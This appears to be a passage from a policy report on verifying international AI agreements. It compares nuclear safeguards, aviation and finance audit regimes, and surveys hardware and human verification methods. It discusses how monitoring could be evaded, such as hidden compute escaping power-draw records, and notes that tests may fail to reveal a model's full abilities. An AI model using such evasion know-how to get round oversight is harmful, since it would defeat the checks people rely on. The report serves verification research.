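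The political steps took longer still. The agency's statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran time to change course. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both have a veto in the Security Council, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council imposed sanctions after a similar report in 2006. The agency had better evidence in 2026, at least up to the attacks, but the major powers no longer agreed on how to respond to it.

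Iran's case is an unusual test because the United States, which sits on the Board, had bombed the sites that inspectors wanted to visit. Iran argues that whatever inspectors learned would reach the United States and could guide more attacks. Britain, France, Germany and the United States call this stonewalling, and it may be. But the Soviet Union had the same worry in 1946, and a government that hosts a leading AI developer would also worry that inspectors' findings could help thieves and hackers as well as military attackers.

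### What would replace each function for AI

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries agreed to declare every training run above a certain size and to keep runs below an upper limit. An inspectorate for that agreement would need an equivalent of each part of nuclear safeguards.

| Nuclear safeguards | Nearest counterpart for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | A treaty on large training runs | The treaty |
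| State's declaration | A list of data centres, chips and planned runs | National laws that make companies report them |
| Material accounting | Records of each chip from factory to scrapyard | Reliable records for chips already sold |
| Inspections, seals and cameras | Site visits, sealed meters and computing logs | Instruments that rival states both trust |
| Additional Protocol | Short-notice visits to undeclared sites | Consent from armies and intelligence agencies |
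| Swabs and samples | Power use, satellite images and whistleblowers | A physical trace of how a developer trained its model |
| Board finding and referral | A vote by member states | A way to act when a major power objects |

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, made this comparison in much finer detail, looking for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. Krawec assessed how hard each would be to build, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would want it, and how soon it could work, but took no position on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". Krawec discussed three of the tools in full and reached very different conclusions about them.

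The most feasible option was a database of public information. The IAEA has software that searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities. It tags each item by country and facility, and an analyst confirms or discards it. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build one without permission from governments or companies.

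Krawec gave voluntary reporting a middling rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore, or report more often. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incidents of misuse, their use of computing power and detailed results of attacks on safeguards.

The last tool is an itemised inventory. Nuclear plants list all their material by type, quantity, form and location. A data centre could do the same for its chips, memory and networking equipment, and submit the list in confidence. The engineering is simple enough, but Krawec rates the tool low for now because no international body has the power to demand the list.

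Unfortunately, the measures that would provide better evidence have lower ratings. A public database consists largely of what companies choose to announce, and a voluntary report would itself need checking. The inventory is the only one of the three that an inspector could compare with the contents of a building. Researchers should still build the database, since the IAEA's strength comes from comparing separate sources of information. If a company declares a small data centre but a local newspaper reports that it has ordered enough electricity for a large one, inspectors would have reason to visit that site first.

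Krawec also lists the agency's technical help programme as a subject for later research. States in good standing get nuclear technology, materials and training, which gives poorer countries a reason to accept inspections. An AI inspectorate could offer computing time or help with testing. That might persuade Kenya to join, but the United States would probably be paying for this help rather than receiving it.

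### Copies, companies and units

The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models are easy to copy. Good accounting will eventually show that 8 kilograms of plutonium have been stolen, but it can't detect the copying of a model's weights, because the developer still has all of them. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on a portable drive. So an inspectorate could account for chips but not for models, and it would have to do its most important work before a developer finished training.

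Critics also object that private companies hold AI technology, whereas governments controlled nuclear energy in its early decades. This difference seems to me less important than it first appears, because private companies in Japan and the United States own nuclear reactors today, and under safeguards the state is responsible for its operators' reports. A state could pass a similar law for AI developers. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a reactor operator loses little if an inspector counts its fuel, while an AI developer could lose its lead if an inspector remembered how it trained a model.

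AI capability also has no agreed unit. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium rests on physics, which does not change. Computing power is the usual substitute for measuring capability, but neither the threshold in the EU's AI Act nor the one in the American federal draft marks a known point of danger. Any such threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more companies under inspection and require a new negotiation.

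Nuclear inspection is also slow compared with AI development. The failures behind the Board's finding against Iran began in 2019, and the report to the Security Council came seven years later. In 2019 OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2, which often could not keep a story coherent for a page. Even the agency's one-month target for detecting lost plutonium would be slow for AI, because a company might train a model, use it internally and copy it to several countries within a month. An AI inspectorate would need staff permanently stationed at the largest sites, and deadlines that a government could not extend by asking for more talks.

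Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, it gains little from more of them. They see no comparable plateau for AI. If a small lead in AI remains valuable, a government has more reason to cheat and to suspect that its rivals are cheating.

### Counting chips and companies

Supporters of an inspectorate reply that it could count chips and the data centres that hold them, even if it could not count models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also points out that governments can withhold chips, but not data or algorithms that have already spread. It describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the data centre confirms the notice before supplying the computing power. An inspectorate could then compare declarations from two companies with different interests,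 unless the developer owned the data centre.

This partly answers the objection about copying, because a thief would need many chips to run thousands of copies of a stolen model. It does not help with a few copies on a few machines, which might be enough for one person who wants advice on making a pathogen.

There are also few frontier developers, so an inspectorate would not need a large staff. METR spent about six months of one person's time on one question at Anthropic. At that rate, asking ten such questions at each of ten developers twice a year would take about 100 people, roughly an eighth of the IAEA's safeguards staff in 2015. Recruiting these people from the developers would be harder than funding their salaries. The inspectorate would also have more developers to cover if it had to follow open-weight models, since the best of those are only months behind the frontier.

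Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, tested the case for counting chips against deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that algorithms might improve quickly, that developers could spread training over many small data centres, and that armies and spies would use the same technology. They concluded that states cannot reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very difficult to verify, for political as much as technical reasons. The fact that chips can be counted is therefore a good reason to start building verification instruments, but not yet a reason to sign a treaty that depends on them.

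Unlike any national tester, an inspectorate with a right of entry in both countries could compare the hypothetical developer's test records in the United States with the meters in the Gulf. The experience in Iraq suggests that its inspector could confirm the declared site fairly quickly but might remain uncertain for years about an undeclared building next door.

### Safeguards do not make a reactor safe

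IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether a power station's nuclear material is where the operator said it was. The national regulator decides whether the reactor is safe to run. The IAEA also publishes safety standards and sends experts to review a plant when a country invites them, but this work is separate from safeguards, and the agency does not license reactors. Japan's nuclear material passed the agency's checks in the years before three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, and those checks were correct because nobody had diverted the fuel.

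An AI inspectorate modeled on the nuclear one could report that a developer had 100,000 chips at a declared site, used them for the training run it had announced and stayed under the agreed limit. For two governments that feared a race, that might be the most valuable report they could get. But a hospital in Nairobi would still not know whether the resulting model gave sound medical advice or could break into the hospital's network. Finding out would require testing the model, and international inspectors would have the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

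## Could an international body certify countries instead of companies?

An international body could check whether each country regulates its own AI developers to an agreed standard, and certify the countries that do. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, would avoid sending foreign inspectors into developers' offices. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the fullest version. Two of the twelve researchers who wrote it worked at Microsoft, and most of the others worked at universities and research institutes.

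### The proposal

Trager and colleagues want governments to set up an International AI Organization, or IAIO. The scheme has three parts:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards for national AI regulators.
2. It audits each country and certifies those that have put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones, using their own laws.

One possible set of standards would require national licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would have to tell its regulator about the planned data and hardware before training began, and a data centre would have to turn away unlicensed customers. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it as methods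 improved.

Certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two versions of this scheme. In the basic version, each government chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its law before it can get a certificate.

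The strong version addresses a common weakness of international agreements. A government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade and goodwill, so each government prefers to leave the punishing to others. If the restrictions are already law, a government has to act to avoid punishing. But Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left the agreement, others might follow, and the strong version might shrink to the basic one or collapse.

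By late 2026 the import rule would also be hard to apply as written. Programmers everywhere use AI, so a ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI could cover almost anything that contains software. A customs officer cannot tell which model wrote the code in a washing machine. Governments could more realistically restrict the direct sale of models and AI services.

### Why it needs no foreign inspectors and no treaty

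An American regulator, for example, would examine American developers, and the IAIO would audit that regulator. The auditors might ask how many licences it had refused and whether its staff could detect a false report, but they would not need to see a model's weights. Trager and colleagues call the national regulator a "firewall" against the spread of secrets. The IAIO's staff would enter a company only if the company's home government invited them, which might suit a small country that could not afford its own regulator. The home government would still impose any penalties.

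*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes audits of countries as somewhat more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than inspections of data centres.

The scheme does not need a universal treaty because countries would enforce it through their own trade laws. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the first members could be "just a few major players", whose combined market would give others a reason to join. Trager and colleagues think the trade measures would be legal because World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions for safety or national security if they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. An uncertified producer would probably argue that its competitors wrote the standards to keep it out.

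The scheme leaves out AI that a state builds for its army or intelligence agencies. This makes agreement easier, but a government could hide a project from the auditors by putting it under military control.

### How aviation audits governments

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three existing organisations. The first is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and manufacturers. ICAO says it had audited 187 countries by January 2025.

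Auditors ask a standard set of questions about a country's laws, inspectors, licences and accident investigations. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO publishes the scores in its *Safety Audit Results* but keeps its separate audits of airport and airline security confidential because the findings could help attackers.

If a government lets an airline operate without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and sends the details to all its members. ICAO cannot ground the country's airlines, and each member decides whether to keep letting them in.

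Thailand, for example, met only 21 of 100 criteria in an ICAO audit in January 2015, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan, South Korea and China soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the FAA barred them from starting new American routes. The EU did not ban them. Thailand replaced its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its safety warning in 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's full rating until 2025.

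Trager and colleagues note that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft probably explain much of this drop, and ICAO began auditing all its members only in 1999. The audits also can't guarantee safe aircraft, because a country with a sound regulatory system can still approve a dangerous one. The Air Current reports that ICAO found no significant safety concern at the FAA even while American lawmakers were criticising the agency's oversight of Boeing.

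### How shipping audits governments

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, made its audits compulsory in 2016. The IMO says it has since audited 168 countries, using auditors nominated by governments, and will start a second round in July 2027.

The International Maritime Organization discloses much less about its audits of countries than the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Under its Member State Audit Scheme, one authorised person from each member country can read the other countries' full reports. The general summaries leave out countries' names, so an exporter choosing a ship learns little from the audits.

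In shipping, the pressure on countries to meet standards comes from ports. A shipowner can register a vessel in a lenient country, but officials at each port can board it, check its condition and detain it. Trager and colleagues note that if a country fails to meet key standards, its ships can be delayed or refused entry. AI has no good counterpart to the port inspection. If an American regulator misses a fault in a model, a Kenyan official can try the model as a customer but cannot inspect its internal workings.

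### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. The G7 countries created it in 1989 without a treaty, and it now has about 40 members. Regional partner bodies apply its rules to most other countries.

Officials from several countries review another country's laws, visit it and rate it. They check whether it has followed 40 recommendations, and separately whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting launderers. The FATF publishes the report. A country with poor results normally gets about a year to improve before the FATF considers putting it on one of two lists:

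- Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June, including Kenya. Four others came off the list in October.
- The "blacklist" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to apply extra checks to Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

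The FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries, but other authorities often tell them to take the listing into account. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to consider the list when they assess customers and transactions. Banks already have a legal duty to assess the risk of money laundering, so a listing affects decisions they would have to make anyway. Companies that buy AI have no similar general duty, so an IAIO list would probably have less effect unless governments created such a duty.

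### Does listing change behaviour?

Several studies have found that less money enters a country after the FATF grey-lists it. The law firm White & Case summarises two early ones in its review, *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. In work for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, uses a wider range of data.

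| Study | Data and method | Estimated drop after grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Payments study summarised by White & Case | Payment messages between banks, 2004–2014 | Up to 10 percent of payments from abroad |
| Banking study summarised by White & Case | Cross-border bank liabilities, 2010–2015 | About 16 percent |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows, with machine learning to help separate listing from other causes | 7.6 percent of GDP |
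| *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* | Bank transactions, capital flows and exchange data, with two statistical methods | 1.3–2.6 percent of quarterly GDP |

The main difficulty is that the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which might lose investment anyway. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* partly addresses this by looking for a sudden change when a listing is announced, since little else about the economy should have changed at that moment. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This design makes it the most convincing of the four studies, and its estimates are much smaller than the often-quoted 7.6 percent, although the measures are not identical. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $30 billion, the drop would be about $390–780 million a quarter, which is still large enough to matter to a finance minister.

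*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), an unfinished working paper, reports results that cast doubt on the view that the FATF's influence comes from investors. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds mostly negative relationships between listing and economic measures in 2008–2015, but some positive ones later, and warns against treating these correlations as effects of listing. According to *UAE grey list removal cements global finance hub status*, a 2024 opinion article from AGBI, the United Arab Emirates spent two years on the list and still ranked second in the world for new foreign investment projects in 2023. A country that is attractive enough to investors can apparently withstand being listed.

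The evidence on law-making is more encouraging. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries became more likely to adopt laws against financing terrorism. Morse's later book suggests this happens because foreign banks move business away from the listed country, whose own banks then lobby for new laws, according to the publisher's summary on Woodslane.

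### Rules on paper, written by a few

Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76 percent of countries complied with the body's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But the same FATF report found a large gap between law and practice. About half of the countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, while only 9 percent were getting adequate results.

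AI audits could easily have the same problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their rules for AI agents, among other things. A country can get a B, the middle grade, by having policies specifically about agents, and the top two grades also require regulatory action. This is a sensible way to grade countries, but an auditor would need to check more closely whether the action worked.

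The FATF's rules also come mainly from its members, while the penalties fall mostly on others. None of the 22 places on the June grey list was a full member in its own right, though two members, Turkey and South Africa, had been on it earlier. Listing can hurt exporters who have nothing to do with crime, because their banks become more cautious about financing trade. Kenya would have reason to worry about an IAIO designed by a few rich countries. Trager and colleagues want countries without leading developers to have seats on its board, but would consider giving more influence to the most advanced countries, which might otherwise not join.

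### The five countries under certification

Before the hypothetical model from the United States reached Kenya, the American regulator would have licensed the developer and the training run, and the Gulf regulator would have licensed the data centre. The data centre's records could confirm or contradict what the developer had told the American regulator. Kenya would not have to repeat this work. It could check that both countries had certificates, and then test the model in Swahili.

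Brazil is harder to cover. Modifying an open-weight model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so the Brazilian firm could fall below the licensing threshold. Regulators would have to count the original training toward the threshold too, or rely on the Americans to prevent a dangerous release.

The United States would currently fail the standards that Trager and colleagues sketched, because it has no compulsory licensing. Even the federal draft law would require large developers to undergo audits but not to get permission to train. Ireland might fail too, since the EU's AI Act does not cover development before a model reaches the market. China's registration system applies to public services, so it would not qualify either. The IAIO would have to start with lower standards or certify none of the main producers.

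### When the largest producer has no certificate

Suppose Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya lower the standards enough to certify one another, but the United States still fails. Under the basic version, each government could decide it needed American models too much to restrict them, but under the strong version they would all have to. Their hospitals, banks and software companies would lose the best closed models, and the most capable open-weight replacements come from China, which might also lack a certificate. American developers would lose a lot of revenue but keep their home market and their models.

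American developers depend on chips from Taiwan, whose factories depend on Dutch machines. If Taiwan and the Netherlands joined the body, an export ban could slow American AI development considerably. But both rely on the United States for their defence, and Washington could retaliate by withholding models, chip designs or cloud services. Neither seems likely to enforce such a ban.

The FATF has already faced a similar problem with the United States. In 2016 it gave the country a low rating for its efforts to reveal companies' real owners, and Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report them. The FATF's reviewers visited again in March 2026. In August the US Treasury permanently ended the reporting requirement for American companies (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). The report from the March visit again rates the United States low on ownership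 and puts it under "enhanced follow-up" (Pycraft, *FATF US evaluation 2026*, 2026), which requires more frequent reports to the FATF but is not grey-listing. Even if the FATF did list the country, banks around the world could hardly avoid American banks, because they need dollars.

Country audits are therefore likely to work best on countries that need foreign business more than foreigners need theirs. They could stop a developer from moving to a small country with lenient rules, which is a real danger, but they would put much less pressure on the countries where the leading developers are now.

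When a country fails certification, others could make exceptions for individual companies instead of banning all its products or ignoring the failure, as the EU has done with airlines. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, then readmitted Garuda and three others in 2009 while the rest stayed banned. An IAIO member could likewise admit an American model if its developer passed a separate examination. That examination would require the developer to let outsiders test its model in depth, which Trager and colleagues designed the scheme largely to avoid.

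## How much can a verifier see without learning secrets?

To test a frontier model in depth, an outsider may need its weights, its training code and data, and records from the computers that trained it. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal these things. The developer therefore has to trust the verifier not to leak them, and the developer's government has to trust the country the verifier comes from. If a verifier could check a claim without learning anything else, it would require much less trust, and even a rival state could do the job.

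Withholding the evidence protects the secrets, but outsiders can't follow the reasoning, as with the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. With unrestricted access, the same inspector might be able to copy the model. Engineers are therefore trying to build equipment that reveals only the answer to an agreed question.

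### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how such equipment could work together. In their framework the prover, which may be a company or a whole country, declares its large computing clusters and what it has done with them. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips. The verifier then has to establish four things:

1. The prover did the work it declared, so the model really came from the stated code and data.
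2. That work complied with the rules. For example, the model passed the required tests.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or scattered chips that add up to one.

A prover that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. Even an excellent test of the declared model is of little use if nobody looks for undeclared models. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with undeclared facilities in Iraq.

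The verifier rules out other work in a known data centre by accounting for the centre's computing power. Suppose the hypothetical American developer's data centre in the Gulf has 10,000 chips, which can supply 24 million chip-hours over 100 days. The operator declares 15 million for training and 8 million for serving customers, which leaves 1 million. The verifier reruns randomly chosen pieces of the declared work to check that the results match. It then works out whether the remaining million chip-hours would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

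Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the number of operations a developer declares may not match the number its chips performed. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier has to judge whether ordinary repetition explains the difference.

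Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. One relies on features inside the AI chips, two on separate devices and three on people. States would ideally use several at once, in case one failed.

### Security features inside AI chips

Security features in a chip could keep a record of its work that its owner would find hard to falsify. One of them, secure boot, makes the chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model. Verifiers using other layers have to infer this from outside the chip.

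A related feature, confidential computing, lets an outsider test a model without seeing it:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program to run the test, and both read its code.
2. The developer supplies the model in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with the questions.
3. The chip decrypts both in a protected part of its hardware that neither party can read.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, which may be just "pass" or "fail".
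5. A digital signature shows that the result came from the agreed program.

This protects the tester as well as the developer. Governments could, for instance, share a secret set of bioweapons questions without letting developers train on them. A Kenyan ministry could test an unreleased model in Swahili without anyone having to trust it with the weights. According to Baker and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

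Confidential computing already works on a limited scale for information that isn't very sensitive, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Secrets that a government would spend heavily to steal may not be safe, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the feature would withstand everything a state could do. The record of similar technology supports that doubt. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features.

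Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An American verifier would also have to trust chips designed by Huawei, and a Chinese one would have to trust Nvidia's.

A bare "pass" also makes disputes harder to settle. The institutes in the first joint exercise could explain their different maths scores only because they exchanged code and logs. If two confidential tests gave different results, nobody could inspect them to find out why. The parties could agree to release more detail, but they would then have to trust each other with it.

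### Devices attached to the chips

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and fit them to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues divide these devices into network taps and analogue sensors.

A network tap copies a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. A secure computer then compares the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Reading all the traffic between chips would require new versions of proprietary hardware, so the strongest taps won't be ready soon. A simpler option is to monitor the connection between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record this traffic for later checking, but the design is still only schematic.

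Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. They reveal little about a model, which makes them easier for a developer to accept but limits what a verifier can prove with them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power record could miss. In the worst case, the record could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. A deliberate attempt at concealment hid at least 41 percent. Under the strictest conditions considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

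In the Gulf data centre, a 5.9 percent margin of error would be about 1.4 million chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, they could do about 2 × 10^24 operations in that time. This is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but twice the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues sketched for an international body. Whether the margin of error is tolerable could therefore depend on the threshold a treaty sets.

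Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, while a much smaller group can answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore have a data centre arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check the arrangement with cameras and visits, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year to set up. But it might interfere with legitimate work on images and video, and it could stop working if developers learn to train models over slower connections.

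None of these devices would find an undeclared data centre. To find one, Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings. A government could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips there and track them until they were destroyed. Millions of older chips would still be hard to trace.

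Governments could practise verification on chips that are already under export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote tours in which an auditor directs someone with a camera through a data centre to confirm that the chips are there. Governments could later use the methods that work to verify an international agreement.

### What employees can reveal

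The remaining layers in Baker and colleagues' framework are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. Each could expose any kind of breach, including attempts to tamper with the chips or monitoring devices.

In a whistleblower programme, employees would see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person. They could then report a false declaration without showing anyone the model. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions. The programme could also offer anonymity and rewards, and Scher and Thiergart would add guarantees of asylum. Interviews would let the verifier question staff and look for inconsistencies, even if nobody had volunteered information.

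Intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its permission, but they seldom show outsiders their evidence. An American agency's report on a Chinese laboratory might persuade the White House but be useless to an international tribunal.

These methods need no new technology, so governments could start using them soon, but it is much less clear how often they would catch a determined violator. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. It is hard to keep so many people quiet, though a small, carefully chosen group might keep a secret. Developers may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this change is well under way. Whistleblower programmes could therefore become less useful as the models become more dangerous.

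### Equipment that rivals build together

If the United States built monitoring devices for Chinese data centres, China would worry that they contained spying equipment. If China built them, the United States would doubt the readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides build and inspect the devices together:

1. Both countries agree on one design, as simple as possible, and use it in their own data centres too.
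2. Experts from both sides examine the design and watch the manufacture and assembly.
3. The country receiving the devices scans them and takes a random sample apart.
4. That country also limits what information the devices can send out, for example by keeping them off the internet.
5. The verifier returns to inspect a random sample for signs of tampering.

Random selection makes cheating risky even if nobody can examine every device. Suppose one side has altered 10 out of 1,000 devices and the other side takes apart 100 chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one altered device is about 65 percent. With 50 altered devices, it is more than 99 percent. The method works only if the inspectors can recognise an alteration, which is why a simple design matters.

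Harack and colleagues point out that monitoring devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could make the parts together in an older factory. Checking a leading AI chip is much harder, because experts cannot examine its whole structure without destroying it.

The two sides would also need somewhere to analyse the evidence. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. While a developer trains a model, network equipment would calculate short codes from the data passing through it. These codes, called cryptographic commitments, do not reveal the data, but they would no longer match the data if someone changed it later.

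The developer would then bring the real data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. If the codes matched, both sides would know the data was genuine. The centre's computers would run the agreed tests and release only the results.

Baker and colleagues describe a smaller version in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The prover controls the surrounding room, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so it can be confident that nobody takes the model away.

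With such equipment, the United States and China could verify each other without an arbiter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers hardware checks especially attractive where a third party that everyone trusts is hard to find. An independent body might still help, since a developer may find it easier to believe that it isn't trying to steal the developer's model. But Baker and colleagues expect a third-party verifier to take longer to set up, and it would lack the major powers' intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

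Kenya could not take the devices apart, so it would have to rely on a joint American and Chinese statement. It would have good reason to trust that statement if each power wanted to expose the other's breaches, but less reason if both gained from ignoring a danger that fell mainly on other countries.

### How soon these methods could work

The three main studies differ on how long this would take.

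| Method | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New security features in AI chips | Severe unsolved problems; existing chips may need replacing | Several years | 2–5 years |
| Devices added to existing chips | Possible, but may require millions of devices | Perhaps several months | 1–3 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible at short notice | Comparatively quick | Less than a year |

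The estimates of several months and three years differ partly because they cover different equipment. Harack and colleagues are describing devices with a narrow purpose, such as recording network traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate the time for a tamper-proof case with a processor that could also restrict what the AI chip does. Several months still looks optimistic for rival governments that would have to agree on a design and inspect each other's work. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their own estimates, which assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

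The studies disagree more seriously about how far to rely on people. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, if fully implemented, could form a complete layer of verification. Harack and colleagues consider methods that rely on staff too unreliable, and too risky for security, to support an agreement on their own. One of their pessimistic assumptions is that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses of AI, so they look for methods that keep the details of those uses hidden.

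Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access can make up for missing technology. If the equipment isn't ready, inspectors could read the code themselves, but they might have to live on site, with limited contact with their own country, until the secrets they had seen were out of date. Governments could start this sooner than most of the technical schemes, but they would have to trust the inspectors far more.

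All three studies nevertheless predict that verification of large-scale computing will become feasible with enough work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies share some authors. Scher also worked on the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board were more divided about verification hardware that would work between states. Optimists thought it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and pessimists thought it was impossible. Spending has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

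On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that makes such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning part of the work, using a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo also provided the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which checked what an H200 was doing from the electric current supplied to it. Its recordings of the current cover training, serving users and work unrelated to AI, and include training that the researchers had hidden in work declared as serving.

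The start-up Lucid Computing is running another test on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which makes this a better trial than a company's test of its own product. But a few racks are far smaller than a frontier data centre with 100,000 chips, where a government might spend billions of dollars trying to cheat.

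Ordinary inspections could begin sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The most demanding kind of audit, which adds destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

### What people still have to decide

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates an agreement's technical checks from its rules and from the institution that enforces them. Better equipment would improve only the checks. A meter may show that a developer stayed below a limit of 10^25 operations, but people have to decide whether that limit is sensible. Likewise, keeping a test's questions confidential does not make them good questions. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed a sufficiently advanced model's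 full abilities.

Such a limit also goes out of date quickly. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot prevent access to a given ability forever. But it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others catch up.

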